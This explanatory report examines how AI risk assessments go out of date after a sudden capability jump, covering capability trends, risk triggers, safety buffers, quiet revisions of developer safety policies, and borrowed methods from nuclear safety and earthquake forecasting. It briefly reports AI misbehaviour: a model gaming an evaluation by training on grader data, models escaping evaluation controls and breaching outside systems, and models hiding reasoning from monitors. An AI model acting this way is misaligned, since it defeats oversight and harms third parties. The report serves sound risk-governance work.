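# Re-assessing AI risk after a sudden step change in capability

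## What a step change is and how it undermines a standing risk assessment

A risk assessment of an AI system sets out what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is and what would prevent it. It is based on tests of one version at one time, but developers, regulators and customers rely on it for months afterwards. That works while new versions improve at about the expected pace. A step change is a gain in capability from one system to the next that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. After a step change, the old assessment may no longer describe the system in use.

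On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a test report on a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the company plotted its models' overall scores against time, the earlier models lay close to a straight line and the new one lay well above it. Anthropic's most recent Risk Report, in which it assesses the dangers from all its models together, discussed nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The company kept the model from general release and offered it to a small number of partners for defensive work. It still concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but it held its earlier conclusion about one danger, AI systems greatly speeding up AI research, "with less confidence than for any prior model". The earlier assessment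 had lost some of its supporting evidence, though nobody had refuted it.

### One high point on a chart

The line in this case came from an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model. The original is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and tests on the same scale. A test is at a model's level if the model gets half marks on it. This lets analysts place a model that has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so its numbers do not match Epoch's. On the AECI, the company's best models had gained about 14 points a year up to Opus 4.6.

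Another measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as a length of human work. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master any ordinary benchmark, and their scores can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. Human working time puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of eight hours on one scale. The time horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which is how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model runs.

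Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some index, and a new model scores 6 points above that trend. There are four possible explanations. In a level shift, progress continues at 12 points a year from the higher start, so a year later the best model is still 6 points above the old trend. In a slope change, the rate itself has risen, and if it has doubled, the lead after a year is 18 points. If the new model is a single outlier, later models return to the old trend. If the score is a measurement error, the extra 6 points disappear when someone repeats the test properly.

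People who must act this month most need to know whether the score is an error, because the old assessment stands only if it is. An outlier's abilities are still real, so if its developer deploys the model, the old assessment fails for that model just as it would after a level shift. Whether the trend has shifted or steepened matters later, because it affects how long the next assessment will last.

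The Mythos Preview results were consistent with more than one of these histories. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores and found the later one between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where it put the break. It did not claim to know whether the new pace would last. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored about one point above the earlier line. At the end of May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either. These results made Mythos Preview look like an outlier, or at most a level shift, but both Opus models belonged to an older series and were weak evidence about successors to Mythos Preview.

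New evidence became available in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its finding that AECI scores have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A steeper fitted line does not by itself prove that the growth rate changed, since a single jump within the period would also steepen it. A better test is whether later models keep moving further above the old trend. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* grants that the public models alone were consistent with a single step at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models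 rule this out. If that is right, then for half a year outsiders who could see only released models had reason to believe the milder explanation.

The tests also had measurement errors, some of which could lower scores and others raise them. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug in its own software that limited how much text a model could hold in view, even for models built to take five times as much. Such a bug can lower an older model's scores and make the next model's gain look larger than it is. Anthropic repeated the Opus 4.6 tests and reported that its conclusions did not change. Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. In a forecasting task, it found the data that the grader used and trained on them. Anthropic threw out the affected runs, which would have made the new model look better than it was.

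### Where real jumps come from

A developer can produce a real jump by spending far more computation on training or by finding a better training method. Researchers measure both with effective compute, the amount of training computation an older method would have needed for the same result. A developer that doubles its computation and also finds a method three times as efficient has raised effective compute sixfold, though a count of chips and running time would show only a doubling. This distinction matters at Anthropic, where METR, as quoted by The Indian Express, was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. METR attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI systems helping with the research. For Mythos Preview itself, Anthropic credited human researchers but withheld the details as "research-sensitive", so outside readers have to take the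 explanation largely on trust.

The other common causes need no new training. One is a better harness, which is the software, tools and memory management through which a model works on a task. The other is more computation at the time of use, such as when an operator lets a model reason for longer before it answers. For this reason, Anthropic treats different settings of one model as separate entries in its index and plots only the best. Its system card describes a task in which the model must make a piece of low-level code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard harness, so on this task the new harness improved the result slightly more than the new model did.

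Anthropic does not base its risk conclusions on this single task, but it shows how an assessment can go out of date even when the model has not changed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole system, including its tools, software and interfaces, as the object of assessment, rather than the model alone.

### What a risk assessment contains

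Capability is only one part of risk. Among the methods that Jackson and colleagues review is one from cybersecurity, the Factor Analysis of Information Risk, which breaks a risk down into how often someone attempts an attack, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss is. In its simplest form:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

For an AI system, these factors depend on four things: the system's capability; the people who might misuse it, or the system itself if it might act against its instructions; the safeguards; and exposure, meaning who can reach the system and what the system can reach. Because the factors multiply, moderate changes compound. If a jump doubles the number of people able to make an attempt and triples their chance of success, expected harm rises sixfold even if the damage from each attack stays the same. Jackson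 and colleagues also point out that simple versions of the method often treat the factors as independent. They seldom are, because a tool that makes success more likely will also attract more attempts. An analyst who updates only the capability figure in last year's calculation will therefore underestimate the risk.

Mythos Preview made each part of the assessment harder to support. On capability, earlier system cards had used a set of research tasks to rule out danger, because a model that failed them could not be close to automating AI research. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the top human thresholds on all of them, so the tasks could no longer distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. The company relied instead on its staff's experience of working with the model, which outsiders cannot easily check.

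The assumption about people is easier to overlook. When assessors judge a task too hard for anyone but an expert, they are guessing what non-experts can do with help. In one trial, Anthropic asked biologists without weapons experience to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 out of 18 possible critical failures, and those who used Mythos Preview made 4.3. The groups were small (10 and 12 people) and no one produced a complete protocol, but the non-experts using Mythos Preview got a little closer. Anthropic was also worried enough about the model itself to hold a 24-hour review of its behaviour before wide internal use, for the first time.

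A safeguard that was adequate for one model can be inadequate for a stronger one, even if the safeguard hasn't changed. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Anthropic acknowledged that, late in its evaluation, it discovered oversights that put it at risk of overestimating how reliable this monitoring is. An assessment of a stronger model needs to test that reliability again instead of reusing the old figure.

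Exposure fell as capability rose, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners and so cut the number of people who could misuse it. A jump in capability therefore need not bring an equal jump in risk. The capability gain was also uneven. It was dramatic in cybersecurity, but Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of designing DNA fragments that evade commercial screening. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged the new model's profile "effectively similar" to that of its predecessors for the purposes of the overall assessment.

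Better behaviour does not guarantee lower risk either. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model on essentially every available measure, but rated the risk from its acting against human intentions as higher than for earlier models, though still very low. A more capable system may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does. METR also distinguished capability from risk when it assessed Anthropic's later models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

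Some developers tie the parts together in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to this form and rests on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one draws support from experience with earlier Anthropic models. A step change threatens both claims, and Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Setting out the argument claim by claim lets a reader see which claims a jump has weakened and which still hold.

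### Why the calendar fails

Many organisations review their risks once a year. This works only if change is slow enough for a year-old judgement to be roughly right, and steady enough that the timing of the review doesn't matter. A step change violates both conditions. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of cybersecurity tests. If an assessment had allowed for twelve months of ordinary progress in that field, more than half of that allowance would have been used up on the day the model arrived.

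Publication dates can understate how long a risk assessment has been out of date, because a company may use a new model before announcing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public learned of the test results. On 8 May METR (2026) posted its outside review of the company's February Risk Report, whose argument on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable" model. By then a stronger model had been in use inside the company for ten weeks, so the review could be sound and still leave out the system that mattered most.

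Conclusions can also change well within a year. In April Anthropic stated that Mythos Preview did not reach its threshold for automated research, which it described roughly as compressing two years of AI progress into one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met its threshold. This was not a simple reversal, because the November finding rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, the company did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, and it had revised the threshold's wording in the meantime. But anyone who had scheduled the April conclusion for review the following spring would have kept relying on it for months after the company had reached a different one. Reviewing more often helps only in part. Anthropic issued a new Risk Report in August, and METR found that the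 public version understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Even steady progress can produce a sudden change in danger. Suppose an attack requires ten steps in a row and, for simplicity, that the steps are independent. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes about 60%. An improvement of less than a fifth on each step has made the attack more than five times as likely to succeed. Scheduled reviews remain useful for slow drift, such as a system's gradual spread to new users, but after a jump, something other than the date has to trigger a re-assessment.

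The work therefore starts before any jump, with a decision about which events or measurements will require a re-assessment. When one of them occurs, the people responsible need a provisional assessment within days, with a stated scope and an expiry date, because they have to decide on access and safeguards before the evidence is complete. They can then check whether the jump is real and test the system with tasks that are still difficult enough to measure its capabilities. They need those results before they can re-estimate the risk and then revise the forecasts that assumed the old pace of progress. Meanwhile, regulators have to determine what they can demand or forbid, and everyone outside the developer has to judge an assessment they didn't write, often with the most informative evidence redacted.

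## Choosing what triggers a re-assessment

A trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to assess the risk again. Developers need to choose their triggers before a jump in capability, because afterwards the company has a release date in view, there is little evidence, and anyone who dislikes a result can call it an outlier. If the company has already written down which scores, security breaches or dates require a re-assessment, its staff can skip that dispute and start testing.

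Apart from legal duties, developers set their own rules for when to re-assess risk. They can tie a trigger to the inputs that go into a model, to test results, to incidents, to events outside the company or to the calendar. Each kind of trigger misses something, so most published rules combine several.

### Inputs, and the gains they miss

Training inputs give the earliest warning, because a developer knows them before the new model exists. A company that plans a training run ten times the size of its last one can book testers months ahead.

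Until February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on inputs to decide when to re-assess a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. It met that description if its gain on automated tests in risky fields equalled a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if it had received six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, though the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order it.

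Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a fourfold rise takes log 4 ÷ log 15 = 0.51 years, or about six months. Both of Anthropic's conditions would then be met at about the same time. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the fourfold rise takes about five months.

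Because growth compounds, doubling the yearly gain from algorithms falls far short of doubling the pace of progress, so the wait shortens by only a month. A footnote in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of ninefold growth in a normal year becoming 81-fold growth in a year at double the pace. Similarly, doubling the pace in the 15-fold example means 225-fold growth a year, or a fourfold rise about every three months. A rule of this kind therefore brings assessments closer together as progress speeds up, unlike a fixed date.

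Inputs, however, are a poor guide to improvements made after the main training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as giving a model tools or having it choose among several attempts, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase on the benchmarks concerned, while any fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. One good technique could therefore improve a model more than a fourfold increase in training computation would, while adding little to the total.

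Those examples are old, but newer models show the same effect. In Anthropic's tests, an experimental harness more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's speedup on a coding task without adding to the model's training computation. Customers also build harnesses, so a developer may not know when one has made its model more capable.

Anthropic's old rule dealt with this problem only roughly. The company counted post-training improvements in calendar time because, it said, it had no metric for their effect. Six months that produced one small trick therefore counted the same as six months that produced ten large ones. The fourfold condition was more flexible than a count of chips because it was based on test performance. A large gain from a new harness could in principle meet it, but only if someone ran the tests with that harness.

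OpenAI's rules have a similar gap. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their safety policies, Zhu (2026) points to a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under it, models that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from a parent model below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That is reasonable if fine-tuning and compression add little capability, but Davidson and colleagues' survey suggests that they sometimes add a lot.

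### Test results and the safety buffer

Test results measure what people worry about more directly than any input does. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if Google judges that it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and that the gain could materially undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

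Google looks for such gains when it completes a post-training run, using facts such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. This can catch some gains that triggers based on inputs would miss. But a general benchmark can miss a gain confined to one field, and Mythos Preview showed how uneven gains can be. The second question also requires much judgement, because a company that has already accepted a risk must decide whether its own reasons still hold.

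Google also sets alert thresholds for its most serious danger levels. An alert threshold is a test result below the dangerous level, meant to give warning when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the danger is and prepares a response. It may also test more often, or move the threshold, if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer is "no longer adequate".

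The safety buffer is the distance between the alert threshold and the dangerous level. Google's passage on it contains no formula, but a simple one follows from what the buffer has to cover:

buffer = pace × (interval between tests + time to respond) + allowance for one jump

If a developer's models gain 15 ECI points a year, tests run every six months and a response takes two months, the buffer must be 10 points plus an allowance for a jump. In the worst case, a model scores just under the alert threshold at one test. The developer's models then gain 7.5 points before the next test and another 2.5 while the company puts safeguards in place. Without the allowance, a 6-point jump in the same half-year would put the newest model 13.5 points higher at the second test, so it would have passed the dangerous level before anyone measured it.

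| Pace (points a year) | Months between tests | Months to respond | Buffer before the jump allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 2 | 10 points |
| 30 | 6 | 2 | 20 points |
| 30 | 2 | 2 | 10 points |
| 30 | 2 | 4 | 15 points |

If the pace doubles, the developer must either set the alert threshold 10 points lower or test every two months. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to double, at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lowering the threshold may not be possible, because existing models may already have passed the new mark. The last row shows that a slow response can undo much of the benefit of frequent testing.

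The allowance for a jump is the hardest term to estimate. An analyst can start from the largest past departure from the trend, but the record is short and the next jump may be bigger. Testing more often does not reduce the allowance if only finished models are tested, since a new model can already contain the whole jump. Testing partly trained versions can catch the gain in smaller steps.

The formula also assumes that danger rises with the general score. In a field such as cybersecurity, a model's ability can jump ahead of its overall trend, so a developer needs a separate scale and buffer for that field.

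A developer can gain time by halting work when the alert comes, because its models then stop improving while it responds. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 because of preliminary tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced that the results were so strong that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

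OpenAI acted when it could no longer show that the model was below the dangerous level, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it. This approach suits a sudden jump in capability, when good measurements take time, but it produces more false alarms. It still requires a test for the specific danger.

### Incidents and outside events

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In both cases, the reason to re-assess was the breach rather than a scheduled test result.

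OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the Astra results as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% more computation, is now mandatory for the company's most capable training runs. Such monitoring can reveal an incident while a model is still in training.

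An incident shows what a system does under real conditions, including things nobody thought to test. But as a trigger it comes late, sometimes after the harm, and only works if someone notices it. Jackson and colleagues, whose study draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found that incident records often omit which AI tool was involved, and that public lists of software flaws typically leave out AI's role even when other sources confirm it. A year with few recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

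Developers can make incidents more useful as triggers by deciding beforehand which ones count, such as any unauthorised access by a model to an outside system, and who must act on them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents. Participants in the workshop also saw a role for institutions that gather incident reports and usage data from across companies and turn them into triggers for review. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share such data directly with regulators.

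Events outside a company can overturn its assessment even if its model has not changed. A newly published method for getting round safeguards weakens every assessment that relied on them. When a rival releases a strong model, attackers may combine it with others or no longer need the first company's model. Such events happen constantly, so a rule that counted every release would trigger reviews all year. A developer can narrow the rule by listing the assumptions behind its assessment, with the evidence for each, and reopening the assessment when an event contradicts one of them. Jackson and colleagues recommend tracking assumptions this way.

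Developers' policies include outside events mainly as reasons to relax those policies. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Zhu notes that the same OpenAI framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Google considers what other publicly available models can do when deciding whether a release is acceptable. One of Anthropic's promises to delay a highly capable model lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

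The argument for these clauses is that if attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, releasing a protected one may add little harm. But the rival's release also raises the total danger, and the developer's earlier estimate of how many people would attempt an attack may now be too low. A developer should therefore have to re-assess after a rival's release, without deciding in advance whether to loosen or tighten its safeguards.

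### The calendar as a backstop

Unlike every other trigger, a scheduled date works even when nobody has noticed a change. It is also hard to argue that a scheduled review isn't due, because nobody can dispute whether six months have passed.

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants generally agreed that updates should be prompted by substantive changes in the evidence "rather than by fixed calendar schedules alone". Their examples are the release of a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, new capability results and the failure of a core assumption. A schedule based only on dates lags behind fast changes and wastes effort when nothing has happened. The participants did not agree on how often to update, but their position is compatible with setting a maximum time between reviews.

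Anthropic's policy has moved towards assessing risk on a regular schedule. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the fourfold and six-month conditions. Zhu identifies the schedule for Risk Reports, which Anthropic issues every three to six months, as the nearest replacement. These reports also serve a different purpose from the old comprehensive assessments, which Anthropic used to decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the new reports as a way for the company to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

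In practice, Anthropic has published risk conclusions without waiting for the next report. It set out those for Mythos Preview in the model's system card in April, between the February and August Risk Reports. If progress ran at double its normal pace, the old fourfold condition would have triggered a re-assessment about every three months, which a three-month schedule would match and a six-month schedule would do half as often.

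The current policy makes a doubled rate of progress part of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company must compare the rate it observes or expects with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. This guards against mistaking a single outlier for a lasting change, but a rate takes time to establish, so unless the company acts on its expectations, such a threshold will respond more slowly to a sudden jump than a test of the new model would.

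### False alarms and misses

Any trigger can be set so low that it goes off constantly or so high that it misses important changes. Suppose a developer produces 20 new model versions a year, 2 of which differ enough to invalidate the old assessment. If a quick check flags versions like those 90% of the time and the others 20% of the time, the developer will carry out five or six full assessments a year on average, two-thirds of them unnecessary, and miss an important change about once every five years.

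Suppose a more sensitive check flags 98% of the important changes and 40% of the harmless versions. The developer then carries out about nine full assessments a year and misses an important change about once in 25 years. It carries out about 24 extra assessments for each miss it avoids. The more sensitive check is worth having if the harm from a miss would outweigh the cost of 24 assessments, as it clearly would for a danger such as a large attack on infrastructure.

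False alarms still matter because testers are scarce. Participants in the workshop worried that both risk modelling and AI evaluation lack the resources to keep up. Staff who investigate repeated false alarms may also start to treat the next one as a formality. Google's framework allows the company to update an alert threshold when a model reaches it but remains far from danger. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but repeated changes gradually use up the buffer, so a company should record each change and the reason for it.

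Developers can reduce the conflict by running light checks often and reserving the full assessment for models that a check has flagged. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out such a scheme for an imaginary developer. It runs light, possibly automated tests each time effective compute doubles, which would be roughly every three months if effective compute grew 15-fold a year. The developer repeats the tests after each phase of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools, opens it to new teams or relies on it for significant internal operations. New capabilities on benchmarks are also a reason to test.

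In the same scheme, the developer does the full assessment before release and whenever there is a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave, what it has access to or the assumptions behind accepting its risk. It also repeats the assessment every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the six-month repeat if nothing about the model has changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is as safe as one already assessed.

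METR's template has the most complete set of triggers among these documents. It covers capability gains that come without retraining, and it applies to use inside the company before release. But it does not bind any developer. METR says the template does not represent its recommendations, and leaves a blank where the developer must justify its chosen trigger points.

### When the rules change

A developer can drop a trigger from a voluntary policy by revising the policy, and readers may not find out. Zhu compared successive versions of safety policies from seven developers, commitment by commitment. Developers had published some account of the changes for eight of the revisions, but these accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. That 64% includes changes where the account gave only a general class of change, not what happened to the particular commitment. For 30% of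 the material changes, the accounts did not mention even the class. For triggers and thresholds the figures were 60% and 18%, so developers usually gave some hint that a trigger had changed but often did not say how.

Anthropic's fourfold condition is one of these cases. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it promised more transparency and accountability. Zhu found that the announcement gave the new schedule for reports but did not mention the removal of the fourfold condition. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest.

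The same revision removed, without mention, a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list in the previous version had only one entry, cyber operations. Anthropic still tested Mythos Preview's cyber abilities closely, but outsiders no longer have its promise to keep such a list.

Other developers have also removed numbers or lengthened intervals. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its threshold for faster AI research. It later cut the example and announced at the same time that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Naver, a South Korean technology company, used to aim for a review every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It replaced that rule with criteria about how people use a system, and mentioned the change in its press release. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework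 every six months, but now promises to do so at least every twelve.

Some revisions make a rule clearer. In April, for example, Anthropic tightened the wording of its threshold for automated research after readers found it unclear. But 75% of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

These figures depend on judgement. Zhu was the only human coder, and he relied for much of the work on Claude models, which are made by one of the companies under study. When he re-examined disputed cases, the 64% figure barely changed, but the other figure fell from 53% to 30%. The finding that developers are quieter about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one holds only on the stricter count.

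California and the European Union already require developers to explain changes to these policies. Zhu argues that developers should also list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Until they do, anyone who relies on a developer's trigger needs to keep a dated copy of the policy and compare it with each new version.

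## Writing a provisional assessment with an expiry date

When a jump in capability triggers a re-assessment, the developer has to decide within days who may use the new system and for what. A full assessment takes longer. OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and took another 25 days to conclude that it had. METR did not publish its study of the pace of Anthropic's October progress until November. Meanwhile, staff may already be using the system. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public learned of its test results.

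If nobody writes a new assessment in the weeks before better test results arrive, people will keep relying on the old one. A provisional assessment replaces it, with a stated scope and expiry date. Assessors only need to work out how dangerous the system could be, given the tests so far, not how dangerous it actually is. They also need to work out which restrictions would make that level of danger tolerable in the meantime.

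Nuclear safety and seismology are older fields with written methods for acting on incomplete evidence. Operators of US government nuclear facilities follow set steps when they find that a safety analysis may be wrong, and seismologists publish forecasts soon after a large earthquake.

### When a nuclear safety analysis may be wrong

Contractors run nuclear facilities for the US Department of Energy. The department approves a documented safety analysis for each facility, which sets out the hazards and the conditions for safe operation. A contractor can make changes without asking the department unless they raise a safety question it has not reviewed.

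A federal regulation, 10 CFR 830.203, sets out what a contractor must do when it learns of a "potential inadequacy" in the analysis itself. According to the text reprinted in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, the contractor must put or keep the facility in a safe condition and notify the department. It must also determine whether the problem raises an unreviewed safety question, for example by making a known accident more likely or a new kind of accident possible. Finally, it must submit an evaluation of the situation's safety before lifting any restriction it has imposed.

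The paragraph on these duties sets no deadlines in days. The U.S. Department of Energy recommends some in its non-binding *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022). A contractor should take no more than 7 days to confirm that the analysis may be inadequate, and no more than 7 further days to determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question. If there is, the safety evaluation should follow within 30 days. The guide recommends no limit if the facility is meanwhile in a mode where the problem poses no hazard.

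The contractor acts on a possible inadequacy without waiting to prove it. The department advises against delaying the declaration for "extensive analysis to determine the degree of inadequacy". An AI developer in the same position could restrict a new model as soon as it had a credible reason to think that the old assessment no longer covers the model, even if it did not yet know whether the model was slightly or vastly better at attacking computer networks.

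Restrictions are also easier to impose than to remove. A contractor can impose them without the department's approval, but if it finds an unreviewed safety question, it needs that approval to lift them. A developer could copy this by letting any of several managers order a hold but only a more independent body end it.

If there is a strong reason to keep a facility running for more than about a month with the problem unresolved, the contractor can apply for a "justification for continued operation". The application describes the permitted operations, the extra controls and when the permission ends. It usually ends when a piece of work is complete, such as a repair that staff have tested and learned to operate, and it should not last more than 12 months. The supporting analysis can be simpler than usual if it is conservative. A contractor cannot use this route to start a planned new activity.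 By the same logic, a provisional assessment should not be the basis for launching a new AI product.

The comparison is limited because engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, and Jackson and colleagues find that this is not true of frontier AI. This difference also affects what counts as a safe condition. A nuclear facility may have an operating mode in which the fault can do no harm, but the nearest equivalent for an AI model is to stop running it and guard the files that contain its trained parameters. Any lighter restriction depends on assumptions about the model's capabilities, which are still in doubt.

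### Forecasts for a fixed period

Most large earthquakes set off smaller ones, and a few are followed by a larger one. In 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Japan two days before the magnitude 9.1 earthquake that caused the tsunami. The US Geological Survey therefore publishes forecasts for the day, week, month and year after a significant earthquake. Each forecast includes its release time and the planned time of the next update. The first uses only the earthquake's magnitude and the record of similar regions, so the agency can issue it early, after waiting at least 20 minutes for the magnitude estimate to settle.

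The method comes from Reasenberg and Jones (1989), in *Earthquake hazard after a mainshock in California*. In the form that USGS uses, the expected number of aftershocks per day of magnitude M or more, t days after a main earthquake of magnitude Mm, is:

rate = 10^(a + b(Mm − M)) × (t + c)^(−p)

Here a reflects how many aftershocks the region tends to produce, b describes how the rate depends on the size of the main earthquake, and p describes how fast the rate falls. The small constant c accounts for the short delay before the rate starts to fall. Adding up the rate over a period gives the expected number of aftershocks, N, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

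Jones and Reasenberg give generic values for California in *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California*: a = −1.67, b = 0.91, p = 1.08 and c = 0.05. For an earthquake at least as large as the main one, M equals Mm, so the term with b disappears and the rate is about 0.0214 × (t + 0.05)^(−1.08). The expected number over the first seven days is N = 0.111, a chance of about 10%. Over the next seven it is N = 0.012, a chance of about 1%. About two-thirds of the first week's expected number falls on the first day, so a forecast that took a week to prepare would miss most of the danger. *Updated California aftershock parameters* (2018) found that California earthquakes produce fewer aftershocks on average than the 1989 values imply, so both percentages are somewhat high by current estimates.

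As aftershocks arrive, USGS combines the regional averages with data from the sequence, so its forecasts start close to the averages and then increasingly follow the sequence. A provisional AI assessment can work the same way, starting from what earlier capability jumps looked like and giving more weight to the new model's own results as they come in.

The comparison with aftershocks fails because the two risks change differently over time. Aftershock hazard decays without anyone doing anything, so a person still using the first week's forecast in the second week will be too cautious. An AI model can still do everything in its second week that it could do in its first, and users may have built better harnesses for it. Ignorance and unpreparedness can shrink, but only if testers run tests, developers add safeguards and defenders repair their systems.

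An out-of-date AI assessment is therefore more likely to make people too confident than too cautious. So when the assessment expires, the permission to use the system should end, and the restrictions should stay in force. If the restrictions lapsed instead, a developer could get rid of them by waiting.

### The procedure

Before any analysis, the developer holds the system back or narrows its use, because either step can take effect within hours and is easy to reverse. Narrowing can mean fewer users, fewer tools or no connection to outside networks. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

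The next step is to list the claims in the old assessment that depended on the old level of capability. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 gives possible examples. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent action, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

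A jump in capability directly weakens the claims about unreliability and concealment. It also weakens the claim about goals, because evidence of good intentions is less reliable if a model can hide bad ones. METR recommended that Anthropic spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. A developer that does this in its ordinary assessments will have most of the list ready when a jump comes.

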